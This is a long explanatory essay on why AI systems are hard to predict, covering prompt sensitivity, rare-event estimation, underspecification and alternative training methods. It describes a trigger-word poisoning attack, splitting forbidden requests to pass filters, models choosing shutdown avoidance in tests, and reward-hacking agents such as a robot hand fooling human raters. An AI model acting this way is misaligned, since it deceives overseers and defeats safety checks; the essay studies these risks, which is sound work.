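Both commercial models are about a year old or more, and newer models reason for longer, which helps in some tests. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 pairs of equivalent problems about what is in front of or behind what. At medium and high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 was nearly perfect on chains of up to 1,024 links. In a separate test with 2,048 links, it got 94% of the original versions right but only 65% of the equivalent ones. But reasoning doesn't always help. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) had models grade robots' performance. Reasoning made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to paraphrases of the robot's instructions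 but made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive.

Older models could be far more sensitive to prompt format. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that changing only a prompt's format could shift accuracy by up to 76 points, and *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports a 30-point shift from changing the character that separated the examples in a prompt.

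Most of a prompt may matter very little. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, had six models turn descriptions of small programs into logical formulas by following a worked example. They then kept deleting pieces of the example for as long as the formulas for two test cases stayed the same. On average, they could delete 65% of its characters, and for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model they could delete 87%. Models are therefore much more sensitive to some parts of a prompt than to others, so someone who rewrites a prompt can't assume that a large edit will have a large effect or that a small one is safe.

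### Rules that could change tomorrow

Rewording experiments measure how answers vary across the wordings that someone has tried. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion essay for Scientific American, the philosopher Arvan (2025) argues that tests can never reliably show more than that. He compares two rules a model might have learned. One is to tell people the truth, and the other is to tell the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. All the evidence from before that date fits both rules, so no test could have told them apart in time. The date has passed, but the argument works as well with a later one.

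Arvan concludes that safety tests provide only the illusion of safety, because someone can invent endless rules of the second kind. In the academic paper behind the essay, he goes further and concludes that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment, whatever the evidence.

This is a version of an old puzzle about learning from experience. In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that every emerald found so far fits the rule that emeralds are green, but also fits the rule that emeralds are green if someone examines them before a certain future date and blue otherwise. *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, a defence of the argument, applies the puzzle to gravity, since past observations can't prove that it won't stop working next year. The paper argues that people can trust the simplest explanation of nature but can't safely do the same with language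 models.

The argument also applies to people. A bookkeeper who has been honest for twenty years could be planning to empty the accounts in the twenty-first. Arvan accepts the comparison and suggests controlling AI as societies control people, with police, military force and social incentives. But employers do trust bookkeepers, especially those with good records. If the argument showed that evidence is worthless, employers would be wrong to rely on those records.

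Arvan's argument also applies to ordinary software, some of which will fail on a hidden date. Programs that store the time as a signed 32-bit count of seconds since 1970 will run out of numbers on 19 January 2038, and normal tests before then would not reveal the fault. Programmers know about it because they can read the code. Nobody can yet read a language model's rules from its parameters, so the argument is stronger for language models than for spreadsheets. This is a reason to want better tools for looking inside models, but it doesn't prove that such tools can't work.

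There can be infinitely many bad rules without a bad rule being probable. Suppose someone gives the plain rule of telling the truth a probability of 99%. The remaining 1% can cover infinitely many rules with dates, with 0.5% for the first date, 0.25% for the second, 0.125% for the third and so on. The total never exceeds 1%. Whether the bad rules should get more than that depends on how training works, not on how many of them there are.

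Training can teach a model a rule with a hidden condition. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, describe an attack in which dishonest raters reward harmful answers whenever a request contains a secret trigger word. The trained model refuses harmful requests as usual unless they contain the word, so a tester who never tries it won't find the problem.

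Arvan also says that the number of possible prompts is uncountably large. It's finite, because vocabularies and prompts both have a limited size, but it is far too large for anyone to test every prompt. Statistical assurance doesn't require that. An opinion poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a country of 300 million as for a city of one million, provided that the pollsters choose people at random. But the sample has to resemble the cases people care about, and Arvan gives a good example of where it wouldn't. No sample of today's conversations includes a model that has power over humanity, so a statistical guarantee based on those conversations doesn't cover that case.

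### A limit on counting mistakes

Spelda and Stritecky, who work on security at Charles University in Prague, asked whether anyone can calculate in advance how many mistakes a model will make when it answers a request it ought to handle safely.

They treat the answer as a guessing game. There is a list of tokens, a list of possible safe responses and a table showing which tokens belong to which response. One of the responses is the safest. For each token in turn, a learner guesses whether it belongs to that response and then finds out. Littlestone's dimension is the largest number of wrong guesses that an opponent can force on the best possible learner. With four possible responses it is at most 2, because a learner that always sides with the majority of the remaining responses eliminates at least half of them with each wrong guess. In general, for a list $C$ of responses,

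$$\mathrm{Ldim}(C) \le \log_2 |C|$$

This gives an upper limit, but the exact number depends on the whole table. Earlier work in computer science had shown that, under a widely believed but unproved assumption, no algorithm can approximate it to within a constant factor in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. The known lower bound grows roughly as

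$$n^{\log n}$$

For a problem of size 1,000, with logarithms to base 2, that is about $10^{30}$ steps, compared with $10^9$ for an algorithm whose time grows as the cube of the problem's size. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that nobody can predict, in this sense, a model's mistakes before it has written its answer and someone has inspected it.

They think this partly helps safety, because attackers face the same obstacle, which they call "safety symmetry". Someone who can only send prompts and look up entries in the table can't calculate the safe responses, and so can't work out exactly what to attack. If the developer has trained the model responsibly, ordinary users still benefit from a safer model, while attackers can't break it predictably. The protection fails if the safe responses leak out or if an attacker has corrupted the training, as in the trigger-word attack.

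Their own tests are small. They picked a question about Littlestone's dimension itself and treated a sentence from a published paper as the safe answer. When they attached that paper to the question, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash both began their answers with that sentence, as predicted. A false hint in the question was enough to produce a wrong answer.

The theorem has weaker implications for real models than its title suggests. Computational hardness concerns the worst tables, and nobody has shown that a real assistant's safe responses form such a table. The mistake count also compares an answer with one ideal response, so a safe answer in different words can be counted as having many mistakes. A company usually wants to know the share of its users who get harmful answers, which it can estimate by sampling, without calculating any Littlestone dimension.

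The benefit for safety is doubtful too. An attacker can find a prompt that works by trial and error, without predicting the model's output. Spelda and Stritecky themselves cite automated searches whose results carry over from one model to another, and the theorem of Wolf and colleagues implies that fairly short prompts can elicit any behaviour that meets its assumptions.

### What a clean test proves

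Suppose a model shows a behaviour at an unknown rate $p$, and $n$ independent trials don't turn it up once. The chance of such a clean result is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

This falls to 5% when $pn$ is $\ln 20$, or about 3. So after $n$ trials without the behaviour, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below about $3/n$. Ruling out a one-in-a-million rate at that confidence takes about three million such trials.

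The rule holds only if the trials are a random sample of the requests the model will get and the checker catches every failure. If it catches only half of them, the limit doubles to $6/n$.

If a model always repeats itself, this kind of testing is harder in one respect, because each new trial needs a new question. Tests with greedy decoding can also miss what a product that uses sampling will do. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the model that did best, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

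### Estimating rare behaviour from fewer samples

Three million trials for every behaviour is too many, so researchers look for shortcuts. Angell and colleagues alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves often, sample from the copy, and correct for the alteration. They do this by adding a direction to the network's internal activity that makes harmful answers more likely. If $p(x)$ is the original model's probability of answer $x$, $q(x)$ is the altered copy's, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ samples is

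$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Statisticians call this importance sampling. Suppose the original gives one particular bad answer once in 10,000 times, and the copy gives it half the time. Each bad answer from the copy then counts as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, instead of 1. The copy will give about 250 bad answers in 500 samples, and 250 × 0.0002 / 500 is 0.0001, the original's rate. With 500 samples from the original, there's a 95% chance of seeing no bad answer.

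In Angell and colleagues' experiments, the method matched direct estimates with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. The match is least certain for the rarest behaviour, because the direct estimates came from 10,000 samples, which contain a one-in-10,000 event only once on average. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, and they tried it only on single questions to models that don't reason before answering.

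This method can also go badly wrong if the copy misbehaves in a different way from the original, which *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. Suppose the bad answer comes in two equally common forms and the copy almost never writes the second one. Most estimates will be half the true rate, with no sign of the error in the sample. If the second form does turn up, its enormous weight will make the estimate far too high. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) instead samples from the original model, but puts more of the effort into unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards the rare event.

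Rewording matters even more for rare behaviour than for test scores. Angell and colleagues had another model produce 25 ordinary rewordings of each harmful request. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was less than one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. An exact rate for one wording can therefore be nearly useless for predicting what users will see.

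Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tackled this problem by using a small batch of requests to forecast the worst request in a much larger one. They estimated the chance that each test request would bring out a behaviour and looked at the ten highest. They found that these extremes follow a pattern in which $-\log(-\log p_n)$ rises roughly in a straight line with $\log n$, where $p_n$ is the chance for the worst request in $n$.

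In practice, each tenfold increase in requests shrinks the exponent of the probability by the same factor. Suppose the worst request in 100 brings out the behaviour once in $10^6$ attempts and the worst in 1,000 does so once in $10^4$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, it will be about 2.7 for the worst request in 10,000, a chance of about one in 460, and about 1.8 for the worst in 100,000, a chance of about one in 60.

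Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their settings, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. The average error was about a factor of 50, so the forecasts that were off by more than a factor of ten must often have been off by a factor of 1,000 or more.

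They did better on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid shutdown under 100,000 system prompts. The average error was 5 percentage points, but 14 when no test prompt had made the model choose the bad option.

The method assumes that future requests come from the same source as the test requests. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt and that people find new uses for models. Their forecasts can therefore account for the scale of use, which is one reason tests miss failures, but not for the new circumstances that worry Arvan. Deliberately searching for prompts that cause a failure can reach circumstances that ordinary samples never include. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding a failure doesn't provide an estimate of its probability.

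### Fixing the form of an answer

An operator can restrict what a model writes instead of filtering its finished answers. At each step of constrained decoding, software removes every token that would break a required format and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If a form has a date field, the model can only put a date there, so the next program won't receive any other kind of text in that field.

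The method guarantees the form of the answer but not its content. If a field for the capital of Scotland accepts any city, the model can still fill in "Glasgow" instead of "Edinburgh". The content can also vary with small changes to the question. Romanou and colleagues told the models to answer the multiple-choice questions with just a letter, and GPT-5 still scored 9.3 points lower when the questions contained typos or odd spacing.

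A format can also hide a model's uncertainty. Suppose someone asks for the year of an undated letter, and the model gives 70% to "unknown", 18% to "1809" and 12% to "1812". If the format allows only years, rescaling gives 60% for 1809 and 40% for 1812, and the user sees a definite year when the model would usually have answered "unknown". Asking for a format may also change the content in other ways, since *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) lists the requested output format among the things later GPT models are sensitive to.

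Controlling a model without predicting its output works best when every permitted output is acceptable. For example, an office that lets a model set the heating can restrict it to whole numbers from 17 to 23 degrees. Nobody needs to know which number the model will choose, because even the worst choice would only make people slightly uncomfortable.

A letter to a patient has no such list of acceptable versions, so the operator needs a filter that judges meaning. Spelda and Stritecky cite a proof, based on Rice's theorem, that no filter can always decide correctly whether an output is acceptable, though they consider the proof hard to apply to real models. A more practical problem is that someone can split a forbidden request into several innocent-looking ones and combine the answers, each of which can pass the filter on its own.

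## Would another training method give more predictable systems?

If language models are hard to predict because they are trained to predict text, systems that learn in some other way should be easier to predict. Many such systems exist, but most of them differ from language models in more than their training, so comparing the two would reveal very little about the effect of training.

Language models usually learn mostly by predicting text, produce open-ended text, and accept almost any input. Each of the other systems in the table differs in at least one of these ways.

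| System | Training signal | Output | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Next token of existing text, then examples and rewards | Open text | Almost any request |
| Image classifier | Labels that people gave to pictures | One item from a fixed list | Pictures |
| Game-playing agent | Points | One of a few joystick moves | One game |
| Diffusion language model | Hidden tokens of existing text, then examples | Open text | Almost any request |
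| Representation-predicting robot model | A summary of the next moment in a video | Robot movements | What the robot's cameras see |

### Labels instead of text

An image classifier trained on labelled photos usually minimises the same penalty as a language model in pretraining, with categories in place of tokens. If 600 of 1,000 people label a blurry photo "dog" and 400 label it "wolf", the classifier with the lowest penalty assigns 60% probability to "dog" and 40% to "wolf". Its answers look steady because the software reports only the top category, as in greedy decoding, and stops after one answer.

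Classifiers also have a version of prompt sensitivity. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to change a model's answer. In the best-known case, from 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google took a photo that a classifier had labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They changed the pixels by amounts too small to see, and the classifier labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

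A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the score for "gibbon" is a weighted sum of the pixel values, $\sum_i w_i x_i$. Someone who knows the weights can move every value by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction helps, which raises the score by

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.007, changing each value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score adds 10.5 to it, which multiplies the odds of "gibbon" by more than 36,000. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.03. Real classifiers are more complicated than a weighted sum, but they respond to tiny changes enough like one for this method to work.

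### Fifty copies of one classifier

Classifiers can also behave unexpectedly when nobody is attacking them. For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. They also made 30 copies of a larger model called BiT, which all started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the last stage of training. They tested the copies on ordinary photos, damaged photos and ObjectNet, a collection of photos that show familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, in percentage points.

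| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photos | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated photos | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Photos with altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies scored about the same on ordinary photos, but the spread between ResNet-50 copies was about 20 times as large on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary photos barely predicted its score on damaged ones. Average scores also didn't show how often copies disagreed about individual pictures. Two ResNet-50 copies gave different answers to 16% of the ordinary photos and 51% of the ObjectNet photos, and two BiT copies did so for 6% and 25%.

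D'Amour and colleagues call a training method underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere. They found this problem in ten copies of a network that looks for eye disease in photos of the retina. The copies differed more on photos from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test.

Underspecification also affects systems that learn from text. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT, an older language model from Google, on the same text with different seeds. How much a copy relied on gender stereotypes depended on the seed, much as chance decided which grammar rule the small models of Zhao, Qin and colleagues learned. It also affects robots that learn by copying people. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), four copies of one robot-arm model learned from the same 50 demonstrations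 and succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 out of 10 attempts. The copies differed mainly in whether the arm started moving at all.

These results suggest that training with labels would not eliminate unforeseen behaviour. The classifiers had a narrow task and a fixed list of answers, but their developers still couldn't tell from the usual test how a given copy would behave on unfamiliar pictures.

### Agents that learn only from rewards

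A game-playing agent can learn without text or labels, by trying moves and getting points. Such agents vary much more in performance between training runs than image classifiers do. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained 100 copies of several kinds of agent on each task. They measured the gap between a near-worst copy (the 5th percentile) and a near-best one (the 95th) as a share of the range of possible or observed scores.

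| Learning method | Tasks | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 5 Atari games | 17.4% |
| Rainbow, an improved DQN | 5 Atari games | 14.3% |
| PPO | 21 simulated robot tasks | 29.3% |
| SAC | 21 simulated robot tasks | 19.9% |
| TD-MPC | 21 simulated robot tasks | 12.0% |

In experiments with image-recognition networks, the gap was never more than 5%. About 30% of the PPO copies failed altogether on one robot task, swinging up a pendulum.

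The image networks and the agents had different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training signal. But one plausible reason for agents to vary more is that their own moves determine what they see next, while a classifier sees the same pictures however badly it starts. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) point out in *Let's Play Again* that a few poor random moves early in training can lead an agent into a strategy it never recovers from.

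They also found that a single trained agent's scores can vary widely from game to game. They trained ten copies of each agent and had every copy play 100 games. On Q\*bert, the scores of one type of agent formed two separate clusters, so it seldom got its average score of 2,425.

Engineers can remove this variation in the same limited sense as in serving. *GzDRL* (2026) describes software in which five training runs with the same seed produced agents with identical parameters. With five different seeds, the final scores had a standard deviation of 7% of their average. Fixing the seed isn't always enough. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) reports little correlation between two sets of results on Atari games that used the same 100 seeds.

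A better remedy makes different seeds lead to similar behaviour. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) starts from agents that choose each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q/T}$, where $Q$ is the agent's estimate of the action's value and $T$ is a temperature. Suppose one training run values two actions at 10 and 9, and another values them at 9 and 10. At a temperature of 0.1, each agent almost always takes the action it values more, so the two agents usually act differently. At 10, both choose close to 50/50.

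The QED method keeps the temperature high while an agent's value estimates are unreliable and lowers it as they improve. A single run has no access to the estimates from other runs, so QED trains two estimators inside every agent and treats disagreement between them as a sign that separate runs would disagree too. Over 18 simulated control tasks, this reduced the difference between runs by up to a factor of 100 and roughly halved the variance in scores, though agents learned somewhat more slowly. Much of the variation between agents therefore comes from the way they learn from rewards, and better methods can reduce it.

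### High scores for the wrong behaviour

Reward-trained agents also produce some of the clearest cases of unforeseen behaviour. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, most of them first-hand. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players get points for hitting targets along the course. Researchers at OpenAI assumed that an agent trained on points would learn to finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle for ever and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire and crashed into others, the agent scored 20% more than human players on average.

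Researchers rewarded agents in the strategy game StarCraft II for damaging enemy units, some of which have shields that recharge. The agents let the shields recharge so that they could damage them again. In a 2021 contest based on the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters and made no progress towards finishing the game.

Human judges don't necessarily solve the problem. In one experiment, people watched a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle.

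These agents lacked most of the features people blame for language models' unpredictability. They hadn't learned from text, each had one task, and an Atari agent chooses between at most 18 joystick moves. Their developers still failed to foresee what they would do, so unforeseen behaviour doesn't require text prediction or open-ended output. The same kind of training also produces welcome surprises. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which had learned partly from human games and partly by playing itself, made a move so unusual that some professionals thought its operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo went on to win the game.

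### Writing text in a different order

Diffusion language models come much closer to a fair test, because they learn from unlabelled text and can answer the same questions as ordinary language models. In training, the model predicts hidden tokens from the words on both sides. To answer a question, it starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many rounds, starting with the positions where it is most confident.

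Diffusion changes the order in which a model writes tokens, but its predictions are spread over several words for the same reason. If the last word of "The dog barked at the" is hidden, the best prediction is still a 60/30/10 split between possible words. A diffusion model also conditions on tokens it has already filled in, some of which may be wrong.

*Dataset-Level Metrics Attenuate Non-Determinism* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much two diffusion models, LLaDA and LLaDA 1.5, change their answers when only the computing set-up changes. The flip rate for a question is the share of set-ups that did not give the most common answer. If four of five batch sizes give B and one gives C, the flip rate is 20%.

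In one study, changing the batch size flipped individual answers, even when overall accuracy hardly moved. The number format also affected answers. When asked which trait a boy had most likely inherited, LLaDA chose the scar on his cheek with 8-bit numbers and his intelligence with 16-bit numbers. The correct answer was his height.

Fang and colleagues ran the same tests on two ordinary models, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across set-ups, in percentage points, averaged over three question-answering tests.

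| What changed | LLaDA | LLaDA 1.5 | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Number format | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Type of chip | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The diffusion models were no steadier than the ordinary ones, and they were much more sensitive to batch size. But the results in the batch size row aren't directly comparable, because the diffusion models answered each question many times with different random seeds and combined the results, and their "batch size" is the number of these attempts that ran together.

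The study also reports "sample-level" deviations, typically of 0.3 to 0.5, as evidence of hidden instability. These figures mostly measure something else. If a model gets a share $p$ of the questions right, its marks of 1 and 0 have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

even if it gives identical answers every time. For Llama 2, which got 78.24% right on one test, the formula gives 0.413. Fang and colleagues report 0.4127 for the temperature settings, although accuracy didn't change between them. The flip rates are therefore much better evidence than these deviations.

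Diffusion models also have settings that ordinary models lack, such as the number of rounds. When Fang and colleagues varied this number from 64 to 1,024 on the HumanEval programming problems, LLaDA's scores averaged 15.4%, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points.

### Typos, answer order and confidence

Seeing the words on both sides didn't consistently make models less sensitive to the prompt in *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026), which compared two diffusion models with ordinary models of similar size. The researchers altered the questions in 32 ways, including typos, missing words and shuffled words. On school mathematics, the diffusion model LLaDA lost 31% of its accuracy on average, compared with 47% for Llama 3, while the diffusion model Dream lost 37%, compared with 32% for Qwen2.5. LLaDA did better than Llama 3 on all three tests in the study,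 but Dream didn't do better than Qwen2.5 on any, so diffusion alone doesn't explain the difference.

The diffusion models resisted one kind of attack better than Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 did. Yadav and colleagues used a method similar to the panda trick to search for up to eight extra tokens that would make a model fail trivia questions. These cut Llama 3's accuracy by up to 44 points and Qwen2.5's by up to 25, but hardly affected the diffusion models. But the search was short, the test had only 50 questions, and other researchers have reported success rates close to 100% with attacks designed for diffusion models.

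The order of writing matters more when a prompt asks for the answer before the reasoning, because an ordinary model then has to give its answer before it has written any reasoning. In *Thinking Out of Order* (2026), asking for the answer first changed Qwen2.5's accuracy by 22 to 67 points, depending on the test, and LLaDA's by less than 15. Dream, whose developers built it from an ordinary model, was in between. This is the best evidence that writing in another order can reduce one kind of prompt sensitivity, though Dream's result suggests that a model's training history matters too.

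A model's confidence helps users decide which answers to trust, but the diffusion models' confidence matched their accuracy less well. On trivia questions, LLaDA averaged 99.9% confidence and got 18.5% right, while Llama 3 averaged 84% confidence and got 54.5% right. Yadav and colleagues had to calculate confidence slightly differently for the two kinds of model, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

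### Predicting a summary of what comes next

LeCun called language models "not controllable" in his slides for a 2025 seminar, according to PPC Land, a trade news site. He proposes a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which changes what the model predicts. One network, the encoder, turns a picture or video into a list of numbers that summarises it. A second network predicts the summary of the next moment, so it doesn't have to predict details such as the movement of every leaf.

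A JEPA model for robots also takes the robot's planned movements as input, and software uses it to choose between plans. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, work with a picture of the desired result, such as a block in a bowl. The encoder summarises that picture as $z_g$. The software then looks for the sequence of movements $a$ whose predicted final summary $\hat{z}(a)$ is closest to it:

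$$a^{\star} = \arg\min_a \lVert \hat{z}(a) - z_g \rVert_1$$

An operator therefore controls the robot by setting an explicit goal, and can change the goal without retraining. The approach is also faster than planning with predicted video. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that an earlier model of this kind took about 16 seconds per action, compared with about 4 minutes for a method that generates the pixels.

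RoboJEPA makes a single prediction for each plan, with no random draw, but the outcome can still be uncertain. Suppose a ball balanced on a ridge rolls left (position −1) 60% of the time and right (+1) 40% of the time, and the model's penalty is the distance between the predicted and actual positions. The average penalty is 0.8 for predicting −1, 1 for predicting 0 and 1.2 for predicting +1, so the best model always predicts that the ball will roll left. It is wrong 40% of the time, and its output gives no sign of that uncertainty. *VJEPA* (2026) proposes a version that predicts probabilities, which would represent the spread of possible outcomes.

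The models in the study ranged from 22 million to 8 billion parameters and learned from 15,022 hours of video of 12 kinds of robot. Zholus and colleagues found that the prediction error follows

$$L(C) = A\,C^{\alpha - \gamma \ln C} + E$$

where $C$ is the computing used in training and the other letters are constants. $E$ is the error that remains however much computing they add, so it plays the same role as the entropy of text in a language model's loss. The formula also predicted the error of larger models than those used to fit it.

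Success at tasks generally rose with computing, but particular skills improved less smoothly. Only models with at least 2 billion parameters reliably kept the gripper closed after grasping an object, while smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object. Ganguli and colleagues described a similar pattern in language models, where average performance is predictable but particular skills are less so.

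RoboJEPA is also prone to the drift that LeCun criticises in language models. It predicts several steps ahead by feeding its own predictions back in as input, so errors can build up. Half of its training objective therefore trains it to continue from its own predictions despite their errors. This suggests that drift is a problem for any model that builds on its own output, whether it predicts words or summaries.

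So far the evidence for JEPA concerns accuracy and success at tasks, and RoboJEPA's tasks were simple, such as grasping, lifting and pushing objects. JEPA systems could plausibly be easier to control, because their goal is explicit. But a picture of the goal can be incomplete, just as a game's score can. If the picture shows a cup on a shelf, a plan can achieve that goal and still knock over a glass outside the frame.

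### Which comparisons are clean

A clean comparison changes the training method and nothing else. Few of the comparisons so far come close.

| Comparison | What was the same | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers and reward-trained agents | Both are neural networks | Task, scoring, source of the training data |
| LLaDA and Llama 3 | Size, form of output, test questions | Training text, later training, ability |
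| RoboJEPA and a language model | Both learn without labels | Inputs, outputs, range of tasks |
| VL-JEPA and a token-predicting model | Image encoder, training data | Number of trainable parameters |

The last row has the cleanest comparison. *VL-JEPA* (Chen, Shukor, LeCun and colleagues, 2025) compares a model trained to predict a summary of a text about an image or video with one trained to predict the text's tokens. The first performed better with half as many trainable parameters. This result doesn't show which model varies more or has more unexpected habits.

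Comparing language models with narrower systems confounds training method with breadth of task, but the comparison can still be useful. Narrow systems should be easier to predict, so it is informative that game agents and image classifiers still surprise their developers. Finding that a narrow robot model was very predictable would show much less about its training method, because the narrow task could be the reason.

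### The missing experiment

Nobody has trained equally general systems in different ways and compared how predictable they are on the same tasks. A good comparison would use networks of the same size, trained on the same text. Some would learn to predict the next token, some to fill in hidden tokens, and some to predict summaries that a small decoder turns into words. All of them would then get the same later training.

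Researchers would need many copies of each kind of model to compare them, and LLaDA and Llama 3 are only one model each. If copies trained in the same way differ by a standard deviation of 2.4 points, as the ResNet-50 copies did on pixelated photos, two single models can differ by almost 7 points by chance. With 20 copies of each kind, the averages would seldom differ by more than 1.5 points by chance.

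The tests would have to cover all three kinds of unpredictability. Researchers could ask each model the same question 100 times, reword the questions, and record predictions of how the models will behave in unfamiliar situations before testing them. They would also have to compare models of equal ability, since a model that makes more mistakes will often vary more for that reason alone.

Parts of this comparison already exist. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compares diffusion with ordinary training on limited text, but it tests which method makes better use of the data, not which is more predictable. Even that question was hard to settle. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of diffusion's advantage to randomly dropping tokens during training, and reports that ordinary models can match it with similar techniques.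 A study of predictability could just as easily mistake the effect of one such detail for an effect of the training method.

Labels and rewards are harder to include, because nobody has built a general system from either alone. Olmo's RL-Zero models were trained on rewards straight after the base stage, but that base model had learned from text. A person writing one label a second, day and night, would need about 480,000 years to write as many labels as the K2 Team's largest model got from its first 15.1 trillion tokens of text.
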